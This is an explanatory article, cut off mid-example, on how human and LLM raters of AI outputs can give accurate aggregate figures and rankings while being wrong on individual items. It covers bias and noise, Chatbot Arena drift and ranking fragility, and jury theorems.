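# When Human Raters Are Right on Average and Wrong on Individual Cases

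## What does it mean to be right on average and wrong on a single case?

Companies that build AI models rely on human raters, or annotators, to judge the models' answers. A rater marks an answer as true or false, or as harmless or harmful, or picks the better of two answers. Developers use these judgments to train models, compare them, and decide whether to release a particular answer. A group of raters can do well at some of this work and badly at the rest, because estimating how often a model is wrong is a different task from identifying which of its answers are wrong.

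Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. Raters check all 1,000 and flag 100 as wrong, but only 30 of the flagged answers are wrong.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Right answers | 70 | 830 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The raters flag 100 of 1,000 answers as errors, and 100 answers are in fact errors, so their reported error rate of 10% is exactly correct. But only 30 of the flags are right, so someone who acts on a single flag has a 70% chance of being mistaken, and the raters miss 70 of the 100 errors. They do have some skill, since 100 flags placed at random would have caught about 10 errors. Still, they judge 860 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while a rater who never flagged anything would judge 900 correctly and report an error rate of zero.

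The estimate is right because the 70 missed errors and 70 false alarms offset each other. Machine-learning researchers call estimating such shares "quantification", to distinguish it from classification, which sorts single items. Sebastiani (2018) explains in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* that accuracy on items depends roughly on the sum of the two kinds of mistake, and accuracy of the total on the difference between them. Here the sum is 140 and the difference is zero. Often only the total matters. In Sebastiani's example, a pollster who wants to know what share of tweets favors a candidate has little interest in any one tweet.

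Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, noted that even a mediocre classifier gives an accurate count if its false positives and false negatives cancel out, but thought they were unlikely to cancel closely when the two classes are hard to tell apart. An accurate classifier can also give a wrong count. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) describes a classifier that recognizes 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of roofs without them. In a city of 10,000 houses, 1,000 of which have panels, it correctly identifies 980 of the houses with panels but also counts 270 without them, for a total of 1,250. It classifies 97% of the houses correctly and still overstates the number with panels by a quarter.

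### The basic terms

An *item* is one thing to judge, here a single answer. An *aggregate* is a figure computed over many items, such as the 10% error rate or a ranking of models. A *trend* is a difference or change in an aggregate. If the raters flagged 150 of 1,000 answers from last year's model and 100 of 1,000 from this year's, the fall from 15% to 10% is a trend. The *base rate* of a property is the share of all items that have it, so the base rate of wrong answers in the example is 10%.

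*Ground truth* is the correct answer for an item, fixed independently of the raters under test. Without it, nobody could say that only 30 of the flags were right. A sum in arithmetic has a ground truth, but it is less clear that "which of these replies is more helpful?" has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often respond without any settled preference, which leaves nothing for the verdict to match. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much a verdict on one item can depend on who gave it, though not which of the two majorities was right.

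In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) define discrimination and calibration for medical risk predictions. Discrimination means giving higher risk estimates to patients who turn out to have the condition than to those who do not. Calibration means that the estimated number of cases agrees with the observed number. Its weakest form, "mean calibration", only compares the average estimate with the overall rate, and the raters in the example pass that test perfectly. A stricter form compares estimates with outcomes among cases given the same estimate, so about 10 in 100 cases with an estimate of 10% should turn out positive. If a flag means "certainly wrong", the raters fail the stricter test, since only 30% of flagged answers are wrong.

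A developer could fix that failure without the raters' help by reading a flag as a 30% chance that the answer is wrong and no flag as about an 8% chance (70 out of 900). These probabilities would be accurate for this set of answers, but they wouldn't show which 30 of the flagged answers were wrong. The ability to tell wrong answers from right ones is called discrimination. Statisticians usually measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, perfect sorting scores 1, and the raters in the example score 0.61.

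Two formulas for predicting heart disease in Britain show that models with similar discrimination can differ greatly in calibration. QRISK2 has an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham has one of 0.776, so they rank patients about equally well. But Framingham overestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues report that, with the same 20% threshold for intervention, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while Framingham would select 206.

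Raters can flag the same number of people without flagging the same people. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, built 880 automated raters from 11 language models, with varied prompts and scoring rules, and had them assess 189 interviews for depression. A rater's average tendency to over-rate determined how many people it flagged, but raters that flagged equal numbers still disagreed on about one participant in five. Human raters could differ in the same way, so two clinics could report the same rate of depression and disagree about who has it.

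### Two kinds of averaging

"Right on average" can refer to an average over many raters who judge one item, or to an average over many items. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice between them to reviewing a restaurant. With 1,000 ratings, a thousand people can each try one meal, which gives a good overall sense of the restaurant, or 20 people can each try the same 50 meals, which gives more information about particular dishes.

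To see which errors each kind of averaging removes, it helps to split error in two. In an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the standard equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the variability of the errors. If *k* raters score one item, and their errors have a common part *b* and an independent part with standard deviation *σ*, the expected squared error of their mean is *b*² + *σ*²/*k*. Adding raters shrinks the noise term toward zero but leaves *b*² unchanged. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with teams of five shooters. One team's shots all miss but scatter around the bullseye, so their average position is close to it. Another team's shots cluster low and to the left, so their average position is also low and to the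 left.

What counts as bias, though, depends on what one averages over. Sibony and Sunstein use criminal sentencing to distinguish sources of noise. Judges differ in overall severity ("level noise"), the same judge varies from day to day ("occasion noise"), and a generally tough judge may be lenient toward certain offenses or defendants ("pattern noise"). The breakdown below sorts these sources, along with two kinds of shared error.

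| Source of error | Many raters, one item | One rater, many items |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise: a passing lapse of attention | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Level noise: this rater is stricter than most | Shrinks | Remains |
| Pattern noise: certain cases strike this rater differently | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| An item that misleads nearly everyone | Remains | Shrinks, if other items mislead in the opposite direction |
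| A lean that all raters share on all items | Remains | Remains |

Items that mislead nearly everyone matter most here. Suppose the 70 missed errors in the example are fluent, plausible answers that most readers would take for true. A majority vote would still miss them with a hundred more raters (jury theorems are the mathematical results on when a majority outperforms its members). But these misses would not distort the estimated error rate if raters also mistook 70 good answers for errors.

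Averaging over raters greatly reduces errors that differ from one rater to the next. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) analyzes scores from 80 trained raters of spoken language. On a scale where 1 means no noise, one rater's fluency score has a reliability of about 0.37, and the mean of all 80 reaches about 0.98. But reliability only indicates whether a new panel of similar raters would give the same scores, so it would stay just as high if all 80 shared an error, such as mistaking a confident accent for fluency.

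When the correct answers are known, we can see the errors that remain after combining many people's answers. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas to nearly 2,000 people online. On average, more than 100 people answered each question, without seeing anyone else's response. The researchers took the most popular response to each multiple-choice question as the crowd's answer. The crowd got 72% of these questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and got the other 28% wrong.

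Averaging over questions made the same crowd look much stronger. It ranked, on average, at the 60th percentile of individual respondents on a single multiple-choice question, but at the 87th over a subject area of 20 questions. Simoiu and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since even people who knew a subject well got some questions wrong. Part of the jump is probably arithmetic, because on one multiple-choice question a correct crowd can only tie with everyone else who was correct. The crowd's higher rank over 20 questions did not make its answer to any one of them more likely to be true.

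Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between averaging over more items and averaging over more raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the source of the restaurant comparison, simulated that choice with data on toxicity, chatbot safety and similar subjects. If a model's score depends on matching the raters' majority vote, extra items help more than extra raters. If the score takes in the whole spread of opinion, more than 10 raters per item are often necessary, rather than the customary one to five. Both results concern which of two models is better in aggregate. In the simulation, the better model draws its responses from the same distribution as the human raters, so the study tested whether a comparison will repeat, not whether the raters are right.

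### How ratings supervise AI models

Much of the training that makes a language model helpful starts from *preference comparisons*, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, so that it can score answers no human has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes a true signal can be recovered by combining the judgments of raters who disagree. They accept this assumption for tasks where the answers clearly differ in quality and raters understand the question the same way and hold stable views, but they doubt it for contested tasks.

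Public leaderboards also use comparisons, but to rank models rather than train them. On Chatbot Arena, a user submits a request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes. A statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry, turns the votes into a ranking. Bradley–Terry assigns each AI model a strength *s*, so that model *i* beats model *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. When there are thousands of votes, one odd vote hardly changes the strengths.

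In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 Arena contests between nine systems, and compared the results with users' votes. They measured agreement on single verdicts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's kappa was only 0.30, yet the ranking from its verdicts put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human ranking. GPT-6 Luna's kappa was 0.05, and its ranking matched on 21 pairs, when coin flips would match about 18. Weak agreement on single verdicts can therefore go with a nearly identical ranking, but it doesn't always. Each contest had only one vote from one user, so some of the disagreement must come from erratic voters rather than the judges.

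People also review an AI model's outputs one at a time. A reviewer reads a proposed answer, piece of code or action, and approves or rejects it before it takes effect.

These uses require different things from the raters. A published error rate only has to be correct in aggregate. A leaderboard requires even less, since it can rank the models correctly even if every win rate is somewhat off. Review requires a correct verdict on each item. The raters in the example would release 70 wrong answers and block 70 good ones, even though their overall figure of 10% is accurate. RLHF is harder to classify. The reward model learns from many comparisons, so scattered mistakes may cancel out, but it then scores answers one at a time, and the language model learns from those scores.

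## Why can many poor judgments add up to a correct trend, and when do they not?

The split between bias and noise also explains when many poor ratings can rank AI systems correctly. Suppose raters score a system's answers from 0 to 100, and each score is the sum of four parts:

rating = quality of the system + variation between items + shared rater bias + random error

The system's quality is the average score its answers deserve. Variation between items comes from the system doing better on some requests than on others. The last two parts are the bias and noise described earlier. Bias is a tendency that all the raters share, such as favoring long answers, and noise is random error that differs from one rating to the next.

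Suppose the variation between items has a standard deviation of 20 points and the random error has a standard deviation of 15. Together they have a standard deviation of 25, because variances add (20² + 15² = 25²), so a single rating is a very poor measure of the system. The mean of *n* independent ratings, each on a different item, has a standard deviation of 25/√*n*, which is 2.5 points with 100 ratings and 0.25 points with 10,000. But averaging does not reduce a shared bias of 5 points, however many ratings there are.

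Biased ratings may still give a correct comparison between two systems. If the bias raises both mean scores by 5 points, it cancels when a developer subtracts one mean from the other. Even quite bad raters can therefore get a trend right, as long as their bias stays the same. The comparison goes wrong if the bias is larger for one system than for the other, or if it changes between measurements.

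Even when raters get the direction of a trend right, they may get its size wrong. The raters in the earlier example, who flagged 100 of 1,000 answers, caught 30% of the wrong answers and flagged 7.8% of the right ones. These two kinds of mistake balance only when the true error rate is 10%. If a new model halved that rate to 5%, the same raters would flag 8.9% of all answers (30% of the 5% that are wrong plus 7.8% of the 95% that are right). Their reported error rate would fall by 1.1 points instead of 5.

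### Two examples with win rates

Votes between two answers work in much the same way. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts and model B on the other 40%, and raters pick the better answer 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it. A then wins 36% of all votes when its answer is better and the rater picks it (0.6 × 0.6), plus 16% when B's answer is better but the rater picks A's (0.4 × 0.4), for a total of 52%.

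If a model wins 52% of 10,000 votes on separate prompts, the standard error is half a percentage point, so its share lies four standard errors above an even split. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 10,000 such comparisons. The ranking therefore has strong statistical support, even though 40% of the votes are wrong and the tally doesn't show which ones.

In general, if A is better on a share *p* of prompts and raters are right with probability *a*, A's share of the votes is

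½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*a* − ½)

This is above one half whenever *p* and *a* both are, so with enough votes A will get most of them. But poor raters shrink the margin, and a smaller margin takes many more votes to detect. In the table, A is better on 60% of prompts and only the raters' accuracy varies.

| Raters' accuracy | A's share of votes | Votes needed for a lead of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
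| 100% | 60% | about 100 |
| 80% | 56% | about 280 |
| 60% | 52% | 2,500 |
| 55% | 51% | 10,000 |
| 51% | 50.2% | 250,000 |
| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

Halving the raters' edge over a coin flip quadruples the number of votes needed to reach the same confidence in the result. A public website can collect that many votes, so a leaderboard can work even with voters whom nobody would trust to judge a single answer.

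Now suppose the raters recognize the better answer 90% of the time when B wrote it, but only 55% of the time when A did. This could happen if B always writes confidently, which makes its good answers easy to recognize and its bad ones hard to spot. The raters' mean accuracy is now 69% (0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 90%), nine points higher than before. But A gets only 37% of the votes, 33% from correct judgments and 4% from mistaken ones. B therefore appears to be much better, even though A still gives the better answer on 60% of prompts.

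More votes make the wrong ranking look certain. After 10,000 votes, A's share is about 26 standard errors below one half. A would come out ahead only if raters recognized its better answers at least 77% of the time. A developer who compared the two groups of raters only on overall accuracy would hire the second group and get the ranking backwards, so the useful test is whether raters make the same mistakes about both models.

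### Agreement on systems and agreement on single items

Researchers in machine translation have studied this gap for years because they need cheap substitutes for human raters. They use metrics, programs that score translations automatically, and check them against human scores. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) distinguishes two checks: segment-level agreement, on individual translations, and system-level agreement, on how whole translation systems score or rank. In these studies the metric is the poor judge and the human score is the standard, so they are evidence about averaging, not about whether the humans were right.

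Even the best metrics do poorly on single segments. DiIanni and Deutsch used English-to-German translations from a 2024 metrics competition. When they pooled all the translations, the best metric's correlation with human scores was .46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variance. When they calculated a correlation for each segment and averaged the results, the best metric reached .42. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, found even lower correlations for six Indian languages. Of the metrics they tried on both translations and summaries, the best had an overall correlation of .29 with human scores.

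*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which metrics agreed with people more closely about whole systems than about single sentences. It also cites work in which comparing single documents led to different conclusions from comparing systems.

Some of the agreement on single items is unrelated to the quality of the answer. DiIanni and Deutsch included a "sentinel" metric that receives only the source text, not the translation. Its pooled correlation with human scores was .26, which put it 13th of 26 metrics and ahead of the widely used BLEU. The correlation arises because the metric predicts which texts are hard to translate, and human scores vary with difficulty. But it gives every translation of the same text the same score, so it is useless for choosing between two translations. In the terms of the model above, it captures variation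 between items and nothing about the quality of the system. A rater who just marks down answers to hard questions could look skilled for the same reason.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared ratings from humans and LLM judges (language models used as raters). The 25 models each answered 20 everyday requests five times, producing 2,500 responses. Three LLM judges rated the responses on five traits, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. Depending on the trait, the correlation between human and LLM ratings ran from .14 to .60 for single responses and from .38 to .78 for each model's average over the same subset.

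| Trait | Agreement on single responses (intraclass correlation) | Agreement on models' averages (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness: caution, refusals | .51 | .78 |
| Verbosity: unrequested elaboration | .45 | .53 |
| Responsiveness: adapting to the user | .42 | .62 |
| Boldness: originality, confidence | .16 | .57 |
| Deference: withholding judgment | .12 | .38 |

The two columns use related but different measures, so the comparison is rough. Agreement increases the most for boldness. People and LLM judges hardly agreed on how bold a single response was, but with about 12 responses per model, they agreed fairly well on which models were bold.

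Verbosity gains the least from averaging. One likely reason is that the LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlated strongly with the models' average word counts (.87), while human ratings correlated much less (.44). If one group of raters gives more weight to length, the difference affects the ratings of every response from a long-winded model, so averaging doesn't remove it.

These figures slightly overstate the LLM judges' agreement with human raters. Contreras chose the 300 responses to cover the full range of LLM scores, which tends to raise correlations. When the LLM averages covered all 2,500 responses, their mean correlation with the human averages was .51, compared with about .58 on the subset. The human averages were noisy because a typical model received only 37 ratings. Splitting each model's ratings into random halves gave reliabilities of .31 to .62.

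In the same study, averaging removed random error but left systematic error. Contreras had each model rate statements about its own behavior, such as whether it gives more background than the user asked for, 30 times per statement. The resulting trait scores were almost perfectly repeatable, with correlations of at least .965 between one half of the runs and the other. But their mean correlation with human ratings of the models' behavior was only .09, and for most traits the scores had little to do with how the models behaved. Each score drew on hundreds of answers, so random error could not explain the mismatch.

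### Why a few systems can make agreement look too good

A high system-level correlation means less when there are only a few systems. Kulkarni and colleagues had three per task. A metric that scored three systems at random would rank them correctly one time in six. If the scores were normally distributed, it would show a correlation above .9 about one time in seven. Rating thousands of sentences doesn't help, because the correlation is still calculated from only three points.

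One very bad system can have a similar effect. If four translation systems are nearly equal in quality and a fifth produces gibberish, a metric that can only detect gibberish will have a system-level correlation close to 1, even though it cannot rank the other four. Oliva and colleagues cite evidence that this matters in practice, since correlations between metrics and human scores weakened among the best systems and among systems of similar quality. Those are usually the systems a developer is choosing between.

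Han and Kim found that an LLM judge with weak agreement on single votes still ordered 34 of 36 pairs of systems as humans did. This is good evidence that averaging works, but the 36 pairs came from only nine systems, and pairs that are far apart in quality are easy to order. A developer comparing two close candidates should expect less reliable results.

### What happens when raters' standards change

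A comparison over time is reliable only if the raters' standards stay the same. Suppose the true error rate halves from 10% to 5%. Raters with unchanged standards would report a fall from 10% to 8.9%. But if they became stricter and flagged 10% of right answers instead of 7.8%, while catching the same share of wrong answers, they would report a rise from 10% to 11% even though the model had improved.

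Chatbot Arena provides a large test of whether this happens. Its users compared two anonymous models and could vote for the better one, call a tie, or vote that "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that did not change during the period. Some were dated versions that the vendor had promised not to change, such as gpt-4-0314, and others were models whose weights anyone could download. The analysis appeared in November 2026, but people cast the votes between May 2023 and August 2024, on models that are now long out of date.

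For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. By August 2024 it was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this long trend comes from many overlapping pairs. But Chen and colleagues also found 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

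Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. A "decisive" vote in the table is one that picks a winner, and all figures are changes in percentage points per month.

| | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

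The measurement model predicts this if voters' standards rise. Voters who choose "both are bad" are comparing the answers with their own standard, so a change in the standard changes the vote. When voters pick the better of two answers, they compare the answers with each other, and the standard mostly cancels out. It may not cancel completely, because a higher standard also changes which contests end in a decisive vote.

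The ranking was not perfectly steady, though. In the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes and only a few early models, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell, at one time to 9.4 points below its starting level. The share was flat in 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes, but the margin of error allows a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over that whole period. The "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points in the same months.

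#### Did the voters change, or the questions?

Voters might have started asking harder questions, which would make unchanged models look worse even if standards stayed the same. Chen and colleagues did not have the text of the prompts, but they had labels for language, code, mathematics and several kinds of difficulty. Adjusting for these reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single exchange, the rise was still 1.30 points a month.

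They also checked whether vendors had quietly changed how they ran the models. Among models whose answers stayed the same length, the share still rose by 1.16 points a month. Website changes didn't explain the rise either, since the share also rose between changes. The estimates from these checks range from about 1 to 2.6 points a month, so the direction of the drift is much better established than its speed.

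The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month among those the researchers could follow for at least a month. The trend therefore probably doesn't come only from a change in who votes, such as sceptics replacing early enthusiasts. The researchers followed network addresses, so a few "voters" may have been several people. Newcomers were harsher too. For each month later that people arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad".

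Chen and colleagues attribute this to experience with better AI models in general. They found no sign that seeing a strong model in one contest made a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that expectations changed slowly rather than in reaction to the previous contest. The explanation is plausible, but nobody recorded which other AI models these people had used. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws, which would affect the votes in the same way as a higher standard.

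The effect on the site as a whole was large. The researchers estimated that an average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Someone who tracked only that share would have concluded that models had not improved.

#### Correcting the drift with models that do not change

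The remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the test and measure how much more harshly raters judge them over time. Suppose the rejection rate for a company's chatbot rises from 15% to 20% over three months. If the rate for the unchanged models also rises by 5 points, the chatbot has probably stayed the same, but if their rate stays flat, the chatbot has probably become worse.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the verdicts on the model. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced that average to 0.19, though three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend.

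This method works even when the cause of the drift is unknown. If prompts had become harder in some way that the labels missed, the reference models would have faced harder prompts too. But the method corrects only for drift that affects all the models alike. For example, if a change in taste lowered the scores of only long-winded models, that drop would remain in their corrected scores.

Sometimes a company needs the uncorrected figure. If users have come to expect more, a product that meets the standard of 2023 will disappoint them, and the uncorrected rating correctly reflects that. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both figures. They also suggest asking voters separately which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable, since one vote currently has to cover both questions.

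### How much a leaderboard's order can tell

The worked example needed thousands of votes to separate two models when one was better on 60% of prompts and the other on 40%. Models at the top of a leaderboard may be closer than that, and their order can then depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change first place. In a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

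In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Upsets like these carry unusual weight in the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the votes into scores. Each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability of a win. If a strong model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, or 19 times as much. One upset still hardly changes the score, but a tiny change can swap the ranks of two models that are nearly level.

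Huang and colleagues were looking for the most damaging of the roughly 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes in that set. They estimated the influence of every vote, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking. Their finding means that these votes could not establish which of the top two models was better, although the leaderboard had to list one of them first. It doesn't mean that the leaderboard is mostly noise, because removing two votes at random would almost never change which model came first.

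| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

A fragile first place can come from close competitors as well as from poor raters. The basketball figure illustrates this, because raters don't decide who wins a game. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, produced a much sturdier ranking than the public sites did. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the questions. They may be right, but MT-bench also had only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would have made first place more secure regardless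 of who voted.

Random or dishonest votes can also distort the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which replacing 10% of the votes with coin flips moved models by up to five places, and another in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, changed the top of the ranking. If voters were equally careless about all models, they would shrink every margin equally, as in the first worked example. Rigged votes favor a particular model, so adding more of them makes the ranking worse.

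#### Related models

A leaderboard can also rank models correctly but be wrong about how often one beats another. Bradley–Terry gives each model a single score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested these predicted win rates against 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. One comparison was between Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from the same family. Based on their results against the same other models, the larger one should have won 60.3% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but it won 64.7%.

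The explanation goes back to an old puzzle in the theory of choice. When people choose between two very different options, such as a poem and a joke, their varied tastes affect the choice in many ways, so the better option wins only somewhat more often. If the options are nearly the same, tastes that apply to both cancel out, and people choose based on the few details that differ. A slightly better copy therefore beats the original more often than its general popularity would suggest.

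Bakshi and colleagues express this by adding a multiplier *k* to the usual formula:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *k* × (score of *i* − score of *j*)

They set *k* to 1 for unrelated models. Leaving out ties, they estimated *k* at 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes within a generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. The 1.37 estimate is the least certain, and it falls to 1.21 when they include ties. Related models also tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions of the same model compared with 35% between unrelated models.

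The correction barely changes the order of the leaderboard. It matters most to a company deciding whether to replace its current model with a new version, because the ordinary scores tend to understate the difference between them. In one case, the scores implied a 55% chance that yi-large-preview would beat yi-large, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes. When Bakshi and colleagues applied their correction to newly released models, they could not establish that it improved the predicted odds. For now, a company with enough direct votes between the two versions should probably use those.

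#### Choosing which results to publish

Averaging removes random error only if nobody selects among the results afterwards. Huang and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who reported that private testing on Chatbot Arena let large developers try several versions of a model and publish only the best result.

Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true win rate of 50%, and collects 1,000 votes on each. The standard error of each measured win rate is about 1.6 points. The highest of the ten results will be, on average, 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, so if the developer publishes that version, it will appear to win about 52.4% of its votes. That is a bigger lead than model A had in the first worked example from giving better answers on 60% of prompts.

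This happens even if no rater is biased. Each of the ten results is an unbiased average with ordinary random error, but the developer introduces a bias by choosing the highest. With 10,000 votes per version, the inflation shrinks to under 0.8 points. It disappears if the leaderboard scores the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and the leaderboard can use the new votes to measure how much.

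## Does asking more people about each case fix the errors?

Averaging over thousands of other answers does little to help a developer who needs the right verdict on one answer. The obvious alternative is to show that answer to many raters and follow the majority. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that the voters are *independent*, so that one voter being right makes it no more likely that another is right. It also assumes that they are *competent*, meaning that each is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the correct majority verdict than a smaller one, and this probability approaches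 1 as the group grows.

Each vote is like the toss of a coin that comes up correct with probability *p*. With enough votes, the share that are correct will almost certainly be close to *p*, and therefore above one half. Each additional pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be right. The pair changes the verdict only if the majority was ahead by a single vote and both new voters vote against it. When that happens, they correct a wrong verdict more often than they overturn a right one, in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*.

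Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.99999999987. They conclude that the premises behind this calculation must be wrong, since real majorities make mistakes about questions of fact. For instance, the large crowds in Simoiu and colleagues' study were often wrong.

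### Why votes are correlated even when nobody communicates

Secret voting stops people from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The advisers all read the same public figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. The same can happen if they share a mistaken theory, or if the weather gives them all headaches.

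Raters of AI answers also see the same text, follow the same instructions and may check a claim with the same search engine. If a fluent wrong answer that cites a plausible source misleads one rater, it is more likely to mislead the next.

The votes become independent again if we hold all these shared influences fixed. Given the same figures, theories and weather, knowing that one adviser made a mistake doesn't help us predict whether the next one will, because only individual factors such as a lapse of attention still vary. The rule that a correlation disappears once its common causes are fixed comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

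But fixing the circumstances undermines the other premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes *general competence*, the probability that a person is right across all cases, from *specific competence*, the probability of being right given particular facts. General competence is the average of specific competence, weighted by how often each set of facts occurs:

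P(right) = Σ P(right | facts) × P(facts)

A person can be right about most cases but wrong about most cases of a certain kind. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's recording. Jurors may still be right in most trials, since most don't involve a lookalike. In this trial, they will probably convict, and a larger jury is even more likely to do so. This is a *misleading case*, one on which the typical rater is more likely to be wrong than right.

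Almost no real decision, therefore, satisfies both the independence and competence premises under the same description. Independence is plausible only if we fix many facts, ideally every shared influence on the votes. But fixing that many facts separates misleading cases from easy ones, and competence is plausible only when the two are averaged together.

### Three jury theorems

The *Conditional Jury Theorem* repairs the independence premise by requiring raters' judgments to be independent only once the relevant facts are fixed. But it also requires each rater to be more likely to be right than wrong for every possible set of facts. If raters met that requirement, no case would be misleading, and a large enough majority would again be infallible.

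Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem* allows misleading cases. It keeps the revised independence premise and assumes only a "tendency to competence", which means that for any ε, a specific competence of ½ + ε must be at least as common as one of ½ − ε. For instance, raters may be right 30% of the time on some cases if cases where they are right 70% of the time are at least as common.

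| Theorem | Independence | Competence | A very large majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet's | Without fixing any facts | Above one half on average | Always |
| Conditional | Once the facts are fixed | Above one half for every set of facts | Always |
| Competence-Sensitive | Once the facts are fixed | High more often than low | As often as the facts favor the truth, plus half the neutral cases |

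Under the third theorem, larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their accuracy has a ceiling:

limit = P(specific competence > ½) + ½ × P(specific competence = ½)

The formula follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the majority becomes certain to choose the answer each member is more likely to choose, even when that answer is wrong. On neutral cases, the majority is right half the time. If 70% of cases favor the truth, 10% are neutral and 20% are misleading, the ceiling on accuracy is 75% (70% plus half of 10%).

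### A worked example

Suppose each rater is right with probability 0.7 on 80% of cases and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%. Within each kind of case, raters make errors independently.

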